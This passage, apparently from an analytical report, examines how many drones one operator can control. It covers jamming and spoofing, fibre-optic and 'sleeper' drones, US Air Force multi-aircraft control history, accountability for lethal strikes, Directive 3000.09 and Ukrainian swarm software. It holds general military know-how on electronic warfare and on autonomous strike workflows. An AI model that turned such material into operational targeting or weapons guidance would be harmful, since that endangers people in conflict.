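Most experiments take place where nobody is trying to interfere with the drones. In war, both sides use electronic warfare to jam or fake the radio and satellite signals that drones rely on. An operator who can control six drones on a test range might control far fewer under those conditions.

### What happens when a signal fails

A remotely flown drone usually relies on three signals: the operator's commands, the video it sends back, and satellite navigation such as GPS. A jammer can block the commands by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. The drone then crashes, or returns to base if it has the right equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). If the jammer blocks the video instead, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where it is going. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* calls video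 an acute vulnerability for both sides, because pilots steer nearly all FPV drones by it.

Jamming satellite navigation signals leaves the autopilot without a position. False signals can be worse because they give it a wrong position. The drone may then fly a steady course to the wrong place, and the operator finds out only by noticing that the camera picture doesn't match the map. False signals would therefore add to the unnoticed problems that took up so much time in the strike simulation.

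The operator's options depend on what still works. If the link is weak, climbing, changing frequency or using a second drone as a relay may help, though someone has to supervise the relay too. If the link is dead, the operator can only wait. If only the satellite position is missing, someone has to work out from landmarks where the drone is.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Jajcay (2025) writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that the drones had no GPS receiver, compass or inertial navigation, so a navigator followed the drone's video and pictures from reconnaissance drones and told the pilot where to fly. The manufacturers left out GPS to save money, but jamming would often have made it useless anyway. Jamming is therefore part of the reason this crew had two people for one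 drone.

### The effect on fan-out

Jamming can shorten the 10-minute neglect time in the running example and lengthen the 2-minute interaction time. A drone that can't tell where it is needs help sooner, and each intervention takes longer if the picture keeps breaking up. The times below are illustrative:

| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 |
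| No satellite position | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Weak link to the operator | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 |
| Both | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 |

The formula doesn't work when a link fails completely. The drone then needs help but takes up none of the operator's time, because no command can reach it. If a single-use drone crashes, its pilot is free to launch another immediately. Heavy jamming can therefore leave an operator with few working drones and not much to do, as happened to the commander in the 2021 trial when the network failed.

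Jamming also makes it harder to judge how long a drone can safely fly alone. The escape-room experiments suggested that operators control fewer robots when they misjudge how long a robot can be left alone. Matlack and colleagues report that the cycle of new countermeasures and redesigned drones often takes only weeks. If an operator learned in March that a drone could fly alone for 10 minutes, that estimate could be badly wrong by May.

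### When all the drones need help at once

Jamming violates the formula's assumption that problems occur independently, because a jammer covers an area and can affect every drone in a group at nearly the same time.

Suppose each of six drones loses its satellite position 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, three or more drones are without a position at once only 1.6% of the time. If one jammer causes all the failures, all six are without a position together 10% of the time. The average number of drones without a position is 0.6 in both cases, so an estimate based on averages would not show the difference.

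When all six drones need 2 minutes of help at once, the last waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes when calls came at random times. If jamming also raises the interaction time to 4 minutes, the last drone waits 20 minutes.

The queue formula for strike approvals also gives the largest group of drones that one operator can rescue. If each drone can wait 6 minutes before the wind carries it too far off course, and each rescue takes 2 minutes, the limit is 6 / 2 + 1 = 4 drones. If each rescue takes 4 minutes, the limit is two.

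Jamming gives a commander a sensible reason to employ operators who have little to do most of the time. With one operator per drone, no drone has to wait for an operator when a jammer switches on. The extra operators can help when drones lose satellite positioning but keep their video, though they can do nothing if the whole link is dead.

A single failure can disconnect many vehicles at once, even without jamming. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage cut the US Navy's satellite link to two dozen uncrewed boats, leaving them adrift off California for almost an hour (Jeans, 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, Reuters). If one operator had then needed to spend 2 minutes on each boat, the last would have waited another 46 minutes. Aircraft will run out of power during a wait that boats can spend afloat.

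Jeans also describes Navy tests in April 2025 in which Starlink struggled because controlling several boats and drones used so much data. The link may then limit how many vehicles one person can control before attention does. Ukraine also depends on Starlink for some of its air defence. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on US satellite services threatened Ukraine's progress against Russia's jet-powered drones.

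### How many drones jamming stops in Ukraine

Jajcay kept statistics on the team's sorties, which give an unusually detailed picture of why flights failed:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming without advance warning | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Hit the target but didn't explode | about 10% |
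| Other failures (the remainder) | about 10% |

Jamming and interference stopped about 37% of sorties and caused almost two-thirds of the failures. These figures leave out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or expected interference. With those included, Jajcay puts the success rate at 20% to 30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and just over half of all requests.

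The 31% figure comes from one team in one of the most active sectors of the front, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights even though enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. The figure is good evidence that jamming can be a leading cause of failure, but it isn't an average for Ukraine.

The losses also have more effect on how much a pilot achieves than on how many drones the pilot controls. At a 43% success rate, a hit takes 2.3 flights on average. It would have taken 1.6 if the 31% of flights affected by jamming had succeeded as often as the others. Jamming raised this team's flights per hit by about 45%, but the pilot would have flown one drone at a time with or without it.

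Crowded frequencies also limited the team. As many as a dozen drone teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. Giving each pilot more drones would have achieved little, since pilots already had more drones ready than they could safely launch.

Other recent evidence also shows heavy jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* reports that operators from Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment say they suppressed 696 Russian drones in 19 days, or about 37 a day, including 646 FPVs. This is the unit's own count, and a loss rate can't be calculated from it without the number of drones that got through.

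Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023, FPV drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. By 2025, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side's jammers could easily cover such a wide range. Molloy found persistent gaps in jamming coverage along the front.

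Forces also can't jam all the time without harming themselves. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI paper based on interviews and observation at the front, found that jamming can effectively close an area to radio-controlled FPV drones. But it also disrupts friendly drones and radios, so units have to coordinate it, often down to platoon level. A multi-drone operator might therefore have a clear signal for long periods and then lose the whole group at once.

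Older loss estimates are now mainly of historical interest because frequencies and guidance have changed so much. For example, Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives a figure covering two months, in a discussion of Shahed attacks. Most Shaheds fly a preset route, so we can learn little about an operator's workload from their losses.

### Flying without a link

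Jamming has also pushed armed forces towards drones that need less help. With Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance, for example, an operator chooses the target, and the drone can continue by itself if the link fails, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Such equipment lengthens neglect time, the period a drone can work without an operator's attention, so it could eventually let one person control more drones.

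How much software raises the fan-out depends on which part of the flight it flies. If it flies only the last minute of a 10-minute flight, the pilot is busy for 9 minutes and the fan-out is (1 + 9) / 9 = 1.1. If it instead flies the first 8 minutes and the pilot takes over for the attack, the fan-out is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. Automatic navigation therefore frees far more of the pilot's time than final-approach guidance, although final-approach guidance may save many drones from jamming.

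Pilots may not trust guidance software enough to look away from a drone. Watling asked Ukrainian operators about "pixel lock", in which software keeps steering the drone towards a chosen patch of the video. One experienced commander said pilots would never use it while they still had video, except against certain targets, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". The operators found it useful mainly against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defence systems and other drones. If pilots use the software only after the video fails, it doesn't free them to fly a second drone.

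Jamming can also disrupt automatic navigation that depends on satellites. GMLRS rockets steer by satellite and motion sensors and need no operator in flight. Yet the share that hit their targets was nearly 70% in 2022 and often about 8% in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming played a significant role in the fall, and better Russian air defences also contributed.

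Some newer weapons navigate by comparing the terrain below with stored data or by tracking movement in camera images. Watling calls them "powered bombs" because nobody actively pilots them. Ukrainian units told him that they are easy to intercept and that few succeed. Launching several of them is closer to firing a salvo than to one person controlling a group.

DARPA tested a more ambitious approach in its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme. In flights at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018, a mission commander began by supervising a group of aircraft. When communications became poor or failed, the aircraft kept following the commander's intent, sharing information and dividing tasks among themselves, according to DARPA. This addresses the problem of simultaneous calls, because the aircraft don't all need the commander as soon as the link fails.

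During the interruption, however, the commander's span of control is zero because no orders can reach the aircraft. This kind of cooperation lets a person send out more drones and resume supervising them later. It suits searches better than attacks that need last-minute approval. *GURU*, for example, describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a person approves consequential actions and can override the system. Jamming the link to that person would prevent both, so the drones would have to hold back or act on earlier approval.

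### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass cable that unwinds behind it. Commands and video travel through the cable, so jamming does not affect them. Molloy dates the first documented use of a Russian fibre-optic drone to March 2024. The typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and some reported flights since then have reached 40 to 50 kilometres.

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard may not be typical, since the Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine relies on cable far less than Russia does. Price is one obstacle, as a 50-kilometre spool has gone from around $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. In spring 2026, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that neither side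 had found an effective countermeasure, although soldiers shoot some of the drones down with shotguns.

Pilots usually fly fibre-optic FPV drones one at a time, even though the cable protects the link from jamming. This suggests that jamming isn't the main reason FPV pilots fly only one drone, since the pilot still has to steer. Flying with a cable may even take more attention. Jajcay, who had no personal experience with this type, writes that the cable can snag on obstacles and that circling a target or doubling back risks a tangle. Several operators Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones. Two drones launched from the same site would also have to keep their cables apart.

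"Sleeper" drones could be an exception. Both sides land these fibre-optic drones beside roads, where they wait for a vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces using them against Ukrainian supply routes in early 2026. If a drone waits for 3 hours and then needs 5 minutes of piloting, the fan-out formula gives (180 + 5) / 5 = 37 drones per pilot. The real number would be much lower, since someone has to watch the cameras and a convoy could pass several drones at once. But one pilot could plausibly handle a few sleepers on different roads.

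Fibre-optic drones can also help radio-controlled ones. One of Molloy's interviewees said they often send a single drone to destroy a jamming station before the other FPVs follow. When this works, the later drones have a clear signal, but each one steered by hand still needs a pilot.

### Drones that faced little jamming

US Predators and Reapers provide a second test of the jamming explanation. For many years they flew mainly over countries such as Afghanistan and Iraq, against armed groups with little ability to jam a satellite link. The Air Force still gave each aircraft a full crew, so jamming can't explain that practice.

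The Air Force might have kept full crews in case it had to fight an enemy with better jammers, though extra people would help only with partial failures, as with smaller drones. A serious threat may lead armed forces to stop using such aircraft. Lord Coaker, the British defence minister who declared the Army's Watchkeeper drone obsolete, argued that the war in Ukraine showed medium-altitude drones of this type were not survivable, according to RUSI's *Replacing Watchkeeper*.

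Jamming better explains why operators near the front in Ukraine control fewer reusable drones than experiments predict, especially for reconnaissance. Software could fly several of these drones between observation points if it always had their positions. Without a reliable position or link, each drone's neglect time (how long it can operate without attention) falls, and a whole group may need help at once.

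The exceptions, in which one operator controls several drones, are consistent with jamming being the limit. Ukraine's multi-drone cargo system navigates without GPS, and Molloy describes the heavy bombers that Ukrainian units fly at night as resistant to electronic warfare. This doesn't prove that resistance to jamming lets one operator control several drones, because both types also fly much of their route without human decisions. But if jamming is what limits reconnaissance crews, better navigation should soon let each operator control more drones, while FPV pilots who steer by hand will still fly one.

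## Organizational caution and responsibility for lethal decisions

The US Air Force gave each Predator and Reaper its own crew, which jamming can't explain. One common explanation is that air forces staff drones as they staff crewed aircraft out of habit, and nobody has made them change. Another is that someone has to answer for each killing, and one person can't properly answer for the weapons of ten drones.

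Organizational habit and responsibility for lethal decisions predict different crew sizes, although people often lump them together as military caution. If habit is the cause, unarmed drones should have crews as large as armed ones, and newly founded units should find it easier to use smaller crews. If responsibility is the cause, large crews should appear only where somebody might be killed, so a drone still hours from its target area shouldn't need its own pilot.

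### Staffing copied from crewed aircraft

The Air Force trained and staffed its drone crews much as it did the crews of crewed aircraft. According to CSIS, it first filled its Predator crews with experienced pilots from crewed squadrons, who retrained in three months. It created a separate career for drone pilots in 2010, but their training still largely followed the traditional course, with simulators in place of aircraft. In a 2009 publication, the Air Force wrote that the personnel models for crewed aircraft also suited drones "with regard to duty day and levels of supervision". It had used those models to work out how many people it needed.

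The Air Force also kept its 1948 rule that only officers may be pilots, while the Army let enlisted soldiers fly nearly the same aircraft. In its defence law for 2017, Congress told the Air Force to use a significant number of enlisted drone pilots, and the service opened the unarmed Global Hawk to them. By 2021 it had announced no such plan for the Reaper, which had most of the unfilled pilot positions. Keeping the rule during a pilot shortage is good evidence that tradition affected staffing.

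General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the CSIS brief. The company would benefit if armed forces could buy more drones without finding more pilots, so the brief's call for one operator to control several aircraft deserves some caution. Its staffing history is more reliable because much of it comes from Air Force publications.

Separately, commanders wanted more flights, and the savings on each flight hour paid for more flight hours. The Global Hawk does much the same job as the U-2, an older spy plane with a pilot on board. By the 2015 fiscal year, Global Hawks were flying more than 32,000 hours a year, but U-2s kept flying about 16,000 to 17,000. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in the 2017 fiscal year, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined.

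This explains why the number of people didn't fall. But heavy demand and the shortage of crews should both have encouraged the Air Force to give each pilot more than one aircraft.

### One pilot, four Predators

In September 2005 the Air Force tested a ground station for "multi-aircraft control", which let one pilot fly several Predators. According to DefenceTalk, testers flew two aircraft at once over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September, and four on 14 and 15 September. *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three circled. Colonel William Coutts, who commanded one of the wings that ran the tests, called the system a "quantum leap".

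Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls (one pilot and four sensor operators) instead of eight. With ten pilots per patrol, the 50 patrols that the Air Force planned to fly by 2011 would need 500 mission pilots. If one pilot could always look after four aircraft, 125 would be enough. That reduction of 375 would be larger than the service's shortage of 260 pilots in August 2015.

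Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman's four-Predator console, described earlier, was the only one at Creech Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*. Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* reports that the whole service had only one such ground station and that crews seldom used it in operations.

General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said in May 2009 that the service still used one crew and one ground station to fly each Predator. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews, and said that controlling more than one aircraft at a time was achievable. Later that year, the system for doing so was still undergoing tests at Creech, according to *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*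 (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis from the Air Force's graduate school, still refers to "proposals" for multi-aircraft control.

In 2014 the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector*, a 25-year plan for its large drones, listed multi-aircraft control among the technologies to develop. By 2021, according to CSIS, the operating model for surveillance drones still required one pilot and one sensor operator for each aircraft. The Air Force seems never to have used multi-aircraft control widely, so it is slightly misleading to say that it gave the technology up.

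### Why the system stayed at one ground station

The Air Force does not appear to have published a reason. Its officials' statements at the time point mainly to equipment and to what the service chose to buy first.

The U.S. Air Force plan states that even controlling several drones on the way to their targets would require a new workstation, with better displays and more automation. It says drones working as a group would need more autonomy than any aircraft then had. Each drone would need to diagnose its own faults, keep clear of other aircraft and carry out the right emergency checklist when it lost its link to the pilot. Without these abilities, a fault in one of four Predators would take the pilot's attention away from the other three.

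Asked in 2009 whether the service would accept the necessary automation, Schwartz denied that there was any resistance. He said sensors had to come first while soldiers were "going through doors and windows", according to SatNews. Demand for sensors may therefore have indirectly kept the number of drones per operator low, by directing money and engineers towards sensors rather than automation.

Merging the jobs of pilot and sensor operator also had to wait for a new ground station. Lieutenant General Robert Otto said in 2015 that one person could do both jobs on some missions "if we architected the ground station to support it" (The World, 2015). This could have eliminated the need for hundreds of the roughly 1,000 sensor operators.

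Workload is also part of the explanation. The Air Force plan calls the use of multi-aircraft control "mission and environment dependent", and a short calculation shows why. Suppose each of four Predators needs a pilot's full attention for a certain share of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often too many of them need a pilot at once:

| Share of time each aircraft needs a pilot | Too few pilots with one on duty | Too few pilots with two on duty |
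|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% of the time | 0.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 30% | 35% | 8% |
| 40% | 52% | 18% |

One pilot could use four Predators to watch quiet roads with few problems. If the four aircraft were supporting soldiers under fire and each needed a pilot 30% of the time, at least one would be waiting for a pilot a third of the time. With two pilots sharing the four aircraft, that would happen only 8% of the time. Workload is therefore a poor reason to limit every pilot to one Predator, even though four would be too many for some missions.

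In 2011, six years after it had flown four aircraft with one pilot, the Air Force was still studying when this would be too much for a pilot. McGrogan and Schneider modelled a Predator pilot's workload and used feedback from active drone pilots to set the level at which a pilot counts as saturated. *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Colombi, 2011) presented related work from the same school.

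There is less evidence about safety. Mark Maybury, a former Air Force chief scientist, told AFCEA that one of the biggest hurdles to more autonomy is proving that a system will behave as expected in a wide range of conditions. The same hurdle applies to multi-aircraft control, since a pilot can leave three Predators alone only if they fly reliably by themselves. But critics blamed some Predator crashes on the Air Force's failure to install automatic landing, so caution about accidents could also have been a reason to automate sooner.

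The case for culture comes mainly from an insider. Matwick (2017), in *AF RPA Training*, an Air Force thesis by an officer who had flown Predators and Reapers, argues that the service adopts automation readily only when it leaves the pilot's importance intact. Matwick gives several examples:

- The Army's Gray Eagle could take off and land automatically from the time the Army bought it. Congress was still funding this feature for the Air Force's Reaper in 2017.
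- Systems that automatically pull a fighter out of a dive existed in some form for three decades before the Air Force introduced one in 2014. By the time of the thesis, it had saved four incapacitated pilots.
- DARPA developed equipment that takes over routine work in existing cockpits. The Air Force was the only service not taking part, which a retired Air Force pilot working for DARPA called "mysterious".

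Matwick attributes the last case to culture but calls this a guess. The examples also fit multi-aircraft control imperfectly, because they concern automation that takes work away from a pilot, whereas multi-aircraft control gives a pilot more aircraft to command. The Air Force plan compares such a pilot to the leader of a four-aircraft formation, a role that fighter pilots respect.

The Army had a different tradition, with enlisted operators and earlier automation, but in 2007 it still needed a crew of two for each Shadow. Global Hawk pilots use a keyboard and mouse, and the aircraft lands itself, but the one-pilot rule applied to it too. Neither the Army's different culture nor the Global Hawk's high level of automation was enough to let each operator control more aircraft.

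The most likely explanation is that the Air Force never paid for a ground station and aircraft good enough to make multi-aircraft control routine, because it wanted more patrols and better sensors first. Culture probably made this worse by delaying the automation that multi-aircraft control required. Even without these problems, the workload on busy missions would have been too high for one operator to control four aircraft.

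### What the Air Force could have done anyway

Flights to and from the target area would have been the easiest place to start giving each crew several aircraft. The U.S. Air Force plan notes that crews could spend several hours controlling each aircraft in transit. Suppose a 16-hour flight includes 2 hours flying out, 12 over the target and 2 flying back. If one crew could handle four aircraft in transit, the 4 transit hours would take only 1 hour of crew time per aircraft. Total crew time per flight would fall from 16 hours to 13, a saving of 19%, without changing how anyone watches or attacks a target.

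A single patrol would have only one-third of an aircraft in transit on average, since transit would take up a quarter of the total flying time. The Air Force would have had to pool about twelve patrols to keep four aircraft in transit, and it had 60 patrols in 2015.

Equipment limits are now a less convincing reason for assigning each operator only a few drones, at least for small aircraft. DARPA's 2021 trial showed that a display and a set of commands for dozens of vehicles can work, although it did not establish that a Reaper could fly in such a group.

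The Pentagon is also trying to reorganize its drone forces. In 2021, CSIS recommended that the Air Force eventually create a separate major command for drones, partly so that drone operators don't have to compete with pilots of crewed aircraft for senior posts. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a broader Autonomous Warfare Command for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026.

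None of the milestones Vincent lists sets a number of drones per operator. The command may still show whether habit is the main obstacle. If it is, a headquarters with its own career fields should soon let each operator control more drones than older units with similar equipment do.

Habits carried over from crewed aircraft explain the Air Force's slowness to give each operator more drones much better than they explain how small drones are flown at the front. Ukraine provides a partial test. Most of its FPV units are only a few years old and never had crewed aircraft to copy, but their pilots still usually fly one drone at a time.

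### Answering for each strike

The argument from responsibility would apply to any armed force, old or new. It runs as follows:

1. Someone must be answerable for each strike, and to be answerable a person has to understand it: what the target is, why attacking it is lawful and who else might be hurt.
2. Understanding a strike takes time, and each new strike takes more.
3. One person can therefore answer for only a limited number of strikes in a given period.

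The conclusion follows from the premises, but it limits the number of strikes, not the number of drones. If a person needs 20 minutes to understand a strike properly, they can answer for 24 strikes in an 8-hour shift. If each drone attacks once every five shifts on average, that person can answer for up to 120 drones. A pilot flying single-use drones that each hit a target after 20 minutes would reach the same limit of 24 strikes while controlling only one drone at a time.

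A limit on how many strikes one person can answer for would limit how many drones one operator can control only if each drone attacks often and the person who answers for the attack also looks after the drone. Neither condition is generally true for US Reapers. The aircraft spend most of their time watching, and a senior officer often approves the strike.

Responsibility for lethal decisions does not easily explain why the Air Force gave each aircraft its own crew even during the flight to its patrol area, when nobody had to answer for a killing. The unarmed Global Hawk also had one pilot per aircraft. When the Air Force tested one pilot with four Predators, that pilot kept control of all the weapons, so one person was still responsible for every missile.

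Some drone pilots see responsibility as part of the job. Patterson, in a commentary on enlisted pilots for an Air Force journal, links the pilot's role to command authority and to accepting accountability for a mission's results. Matwick asked a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school about a DARPA system that lets a controller on the ground choose and release an aircraft's weapons. The graduate saw no use for it and said the decision to release should stay with the pilot. The Marine Corps and the Army's special operations aviators, however, were adopting it.

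These views are a reason to keep a pilot in charge of each weapon, but they still allow one pilot to control several aircraft, as long as no two have to attack at the same moment.

### How much must a person understand?

The first premise is stronger for some weapons than for others. A commander who orders an artillery barrage answers for it without seeing where each shell lands. When deciding to fire, the commander has to understand the target, the likely spread of the shells and who is nearby. By this standard, someone could answer for many drone strikes without watching each one.

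Critics of autonomous weapons reply that a shell doesn't select its own target, and the commander knows roughly where it will land. A drone that searches an area for vehicles may attack one the commander never knew about, for a reason the commander couldn't have predicted. How much a person must understand about each strike therefore depends on how well they can predict what the weapon will do.

A large crew doesn't guarantee this understanding either. Many people were involved in the Kabul strike, but each understood only part of what was happening, which also made it harder to say who should be held responsible for the strike.

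The second premise depends on how much the strikes have in common. Suppose a commander spends 30 minutes studying an area of open fields and then permits attacks on any tank found there in the next hour. That averages 3 minutes per attack if ten follow and 1 minute if 30 follow. The review takes 30 minutes either way, so this kind of approval largely removes the limit on the number of strikes.

The objection is that it does so by removing the substance of the first premise, because the commander now understands a rule, "attack tanks in these fields", and not the individual strikes. A tank crew that has climbed out and is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but the rule doesn't cover this case. Someone who watched the tank before the attack might notice the surrender, but the commander can't, having approved the area 40 minutes earlier.

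Supporters of advance approval can partly answer this objection by narrowing the rule to a shorter period, a place without civilians and objects that software recognises reliably. Each restriction makes the strikes more alike, so someone who understands one comes closer to understanding them all, but it also leaves fewer targets. In a place where people surrender, flee or mix with civilians, the strikes differ too much for one decision to cover them, and the second premise holds again.

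So the argument supports limiting how many different strikes one person approves in an hour, but not how many drones that person sends out to search.

### What the rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

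The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate" as a number of seconds, people or drones. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so even in this more tightly controlled category, one selection can cover several targets.

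The directive neither sets a maximum number of drones per operator nor bans autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of its emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive assigns senior officials to oversee the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. Commanders and operators must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

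Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, since it sets rules for weapons that select targets themselves. The official's statement fits the directive if "in the loop" means that a person decides to activate the weapon, but then one person could activate many drones.

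Some of the directive's safeguards could still indirectly limit how many drones one operator controls. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that its procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and allow someone to stop them. An operator with 50 drones can stop them all with one command, but needs longer to stop only the one that has picked the wrong vehicle, because the operator has to notice the mistake and find that drone. If a test required operators to do this within 10 seconds, few could pass with 50 drones in separate places.

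Gallego fears that a hurried update could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Trump's order calls for weapons that respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That requirement determines whose orders a weapon must follow but does not specify how many weapons one person may direct.

The revision could change which part of an attack the rules cover. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes classifying the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then examine how the software chooses targets, even if a separate pilot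 flew each drone that attacked them.

The law of armed conflict also regulates attacks, not the number of drones an operator controls. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and they must call off the attack if it becomes clear that they misjudged the target or the harm. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid excessive harm.

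These duties restrict advance approval. The protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one target, so a commander can't approve a drone attack on the whole town as a single objective. The duties may also indirectly limit how many drones one operator controls. An operator with 5 seconds per target could argue that a longer check wasn't feasible, but the commander caused that time shortage by assigning so many armed drones, and could plausibly have failed in the duty to take precautions.

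### Blame without control

The rules could also lead to the wrong person being held responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This keeps a commander from blaming a program, but it doesn't ensure that the operator had any real chance to prevent a mistake.

Suppose twelve drones each propose an attack at the same moment, and the software fires after 30 seconds unless the supervisor objects. If checking each proposal takes 10 seconds, the supervisor can check only three before the deadline. The other nine drones fire without anyone having checked their proposals, yet the supervisor has formally accepted all twelve attacks.

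The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the people who designed it, bought it or decided how many operators to employ.

Something similar can happen without autonomous weapons. According to SatNews, John Young, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing off its Predators, which then crashed because of human error. "Human error" accurately describes a pilot's bad landing, but it hides the decision to make pilots manually land a type of aircraft that could have landed itself.

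Giving each drone its own operator would help in the example, since 30 seconds is enough for one 10-second check. Changing the default so that the drones held their fire until the supervisor approved would also help, without adding operators. The supervisor could then check all twelve in 2 minutes and would be responsible only for attacks he or she had checked. However, some targets might escape, and a commander watching them go might press the supervisor to check faster.

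Fear of unfair blame could make operators refuse to supervise more drones, and they would have good reason to refuse. There is little direct evidence that this fear limits how many drones each operator controls today, and it can't explain crew sizes on unarmed flights. It matters more for future systems, in which the number of proposed attacks could grow much faster than the number of people checking them. A commander who gives one supervisor twelve armed drones and 30 seconds to veto their attacks has chosen those conditions, and should answer for any attacks the supervisor had no time to check.

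## What AI-enabled swarms claim and what combat units do

Several companies and armies now say that AI lets one person command dozens or hundreds of drones. The largest numbers come from designs and tests. Public figures for Ukrainian units in combat range from three to eight drones per operator.

### Swarmer

Swarmer is a Ukrainian company whose shares have traded on the US Nasdaq exchange since March 2026. Its software coordinates drones from different manufacturers. People quote at least five numbers for it:

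| Drones | What the number describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 690 | The most the software can handle by design | Serhii Kupriienko, the chief executive |
| 100 | A test in preparation in September 2025 | The company |
| 25 | The largest test by September 2025 | Kupriienko |
| 8 | The largest group in combat | A Ukrainian officer, about other units |
| 3 | The usual group in combat | The same officer, about his own unit |

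The combat figures come from an article in The Wall Street Journal (2025), published on 2 September. A long extract in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* shows who supplied each number. The officer, unnamed in the article, said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He is the best source for the figure of three because he was describing his own unit's work and wasn't selling anything.

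*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical attack on a trench, in which one drone searches and two carry bombs. The operator marks a zone on the map, looks at the targets that the software has marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and orders the strike. The drones then set the order and timing of the bombers' attacks based on distance, battery charge and remaining bombs. They keep attacking until the software classifies the target as destroyed. The operator may be able to send them orders only once a minute.

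The crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator, while a conventional setup would need nine people, according to Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. If both crews fly three drones, the mission crew falls from three people per drone to one, although "one operator controls a swarm" still means three people for three drones. This saving is much larger than a Reaper unit would get from a wider span of control, because the software took over the work that most of the nine were doing.

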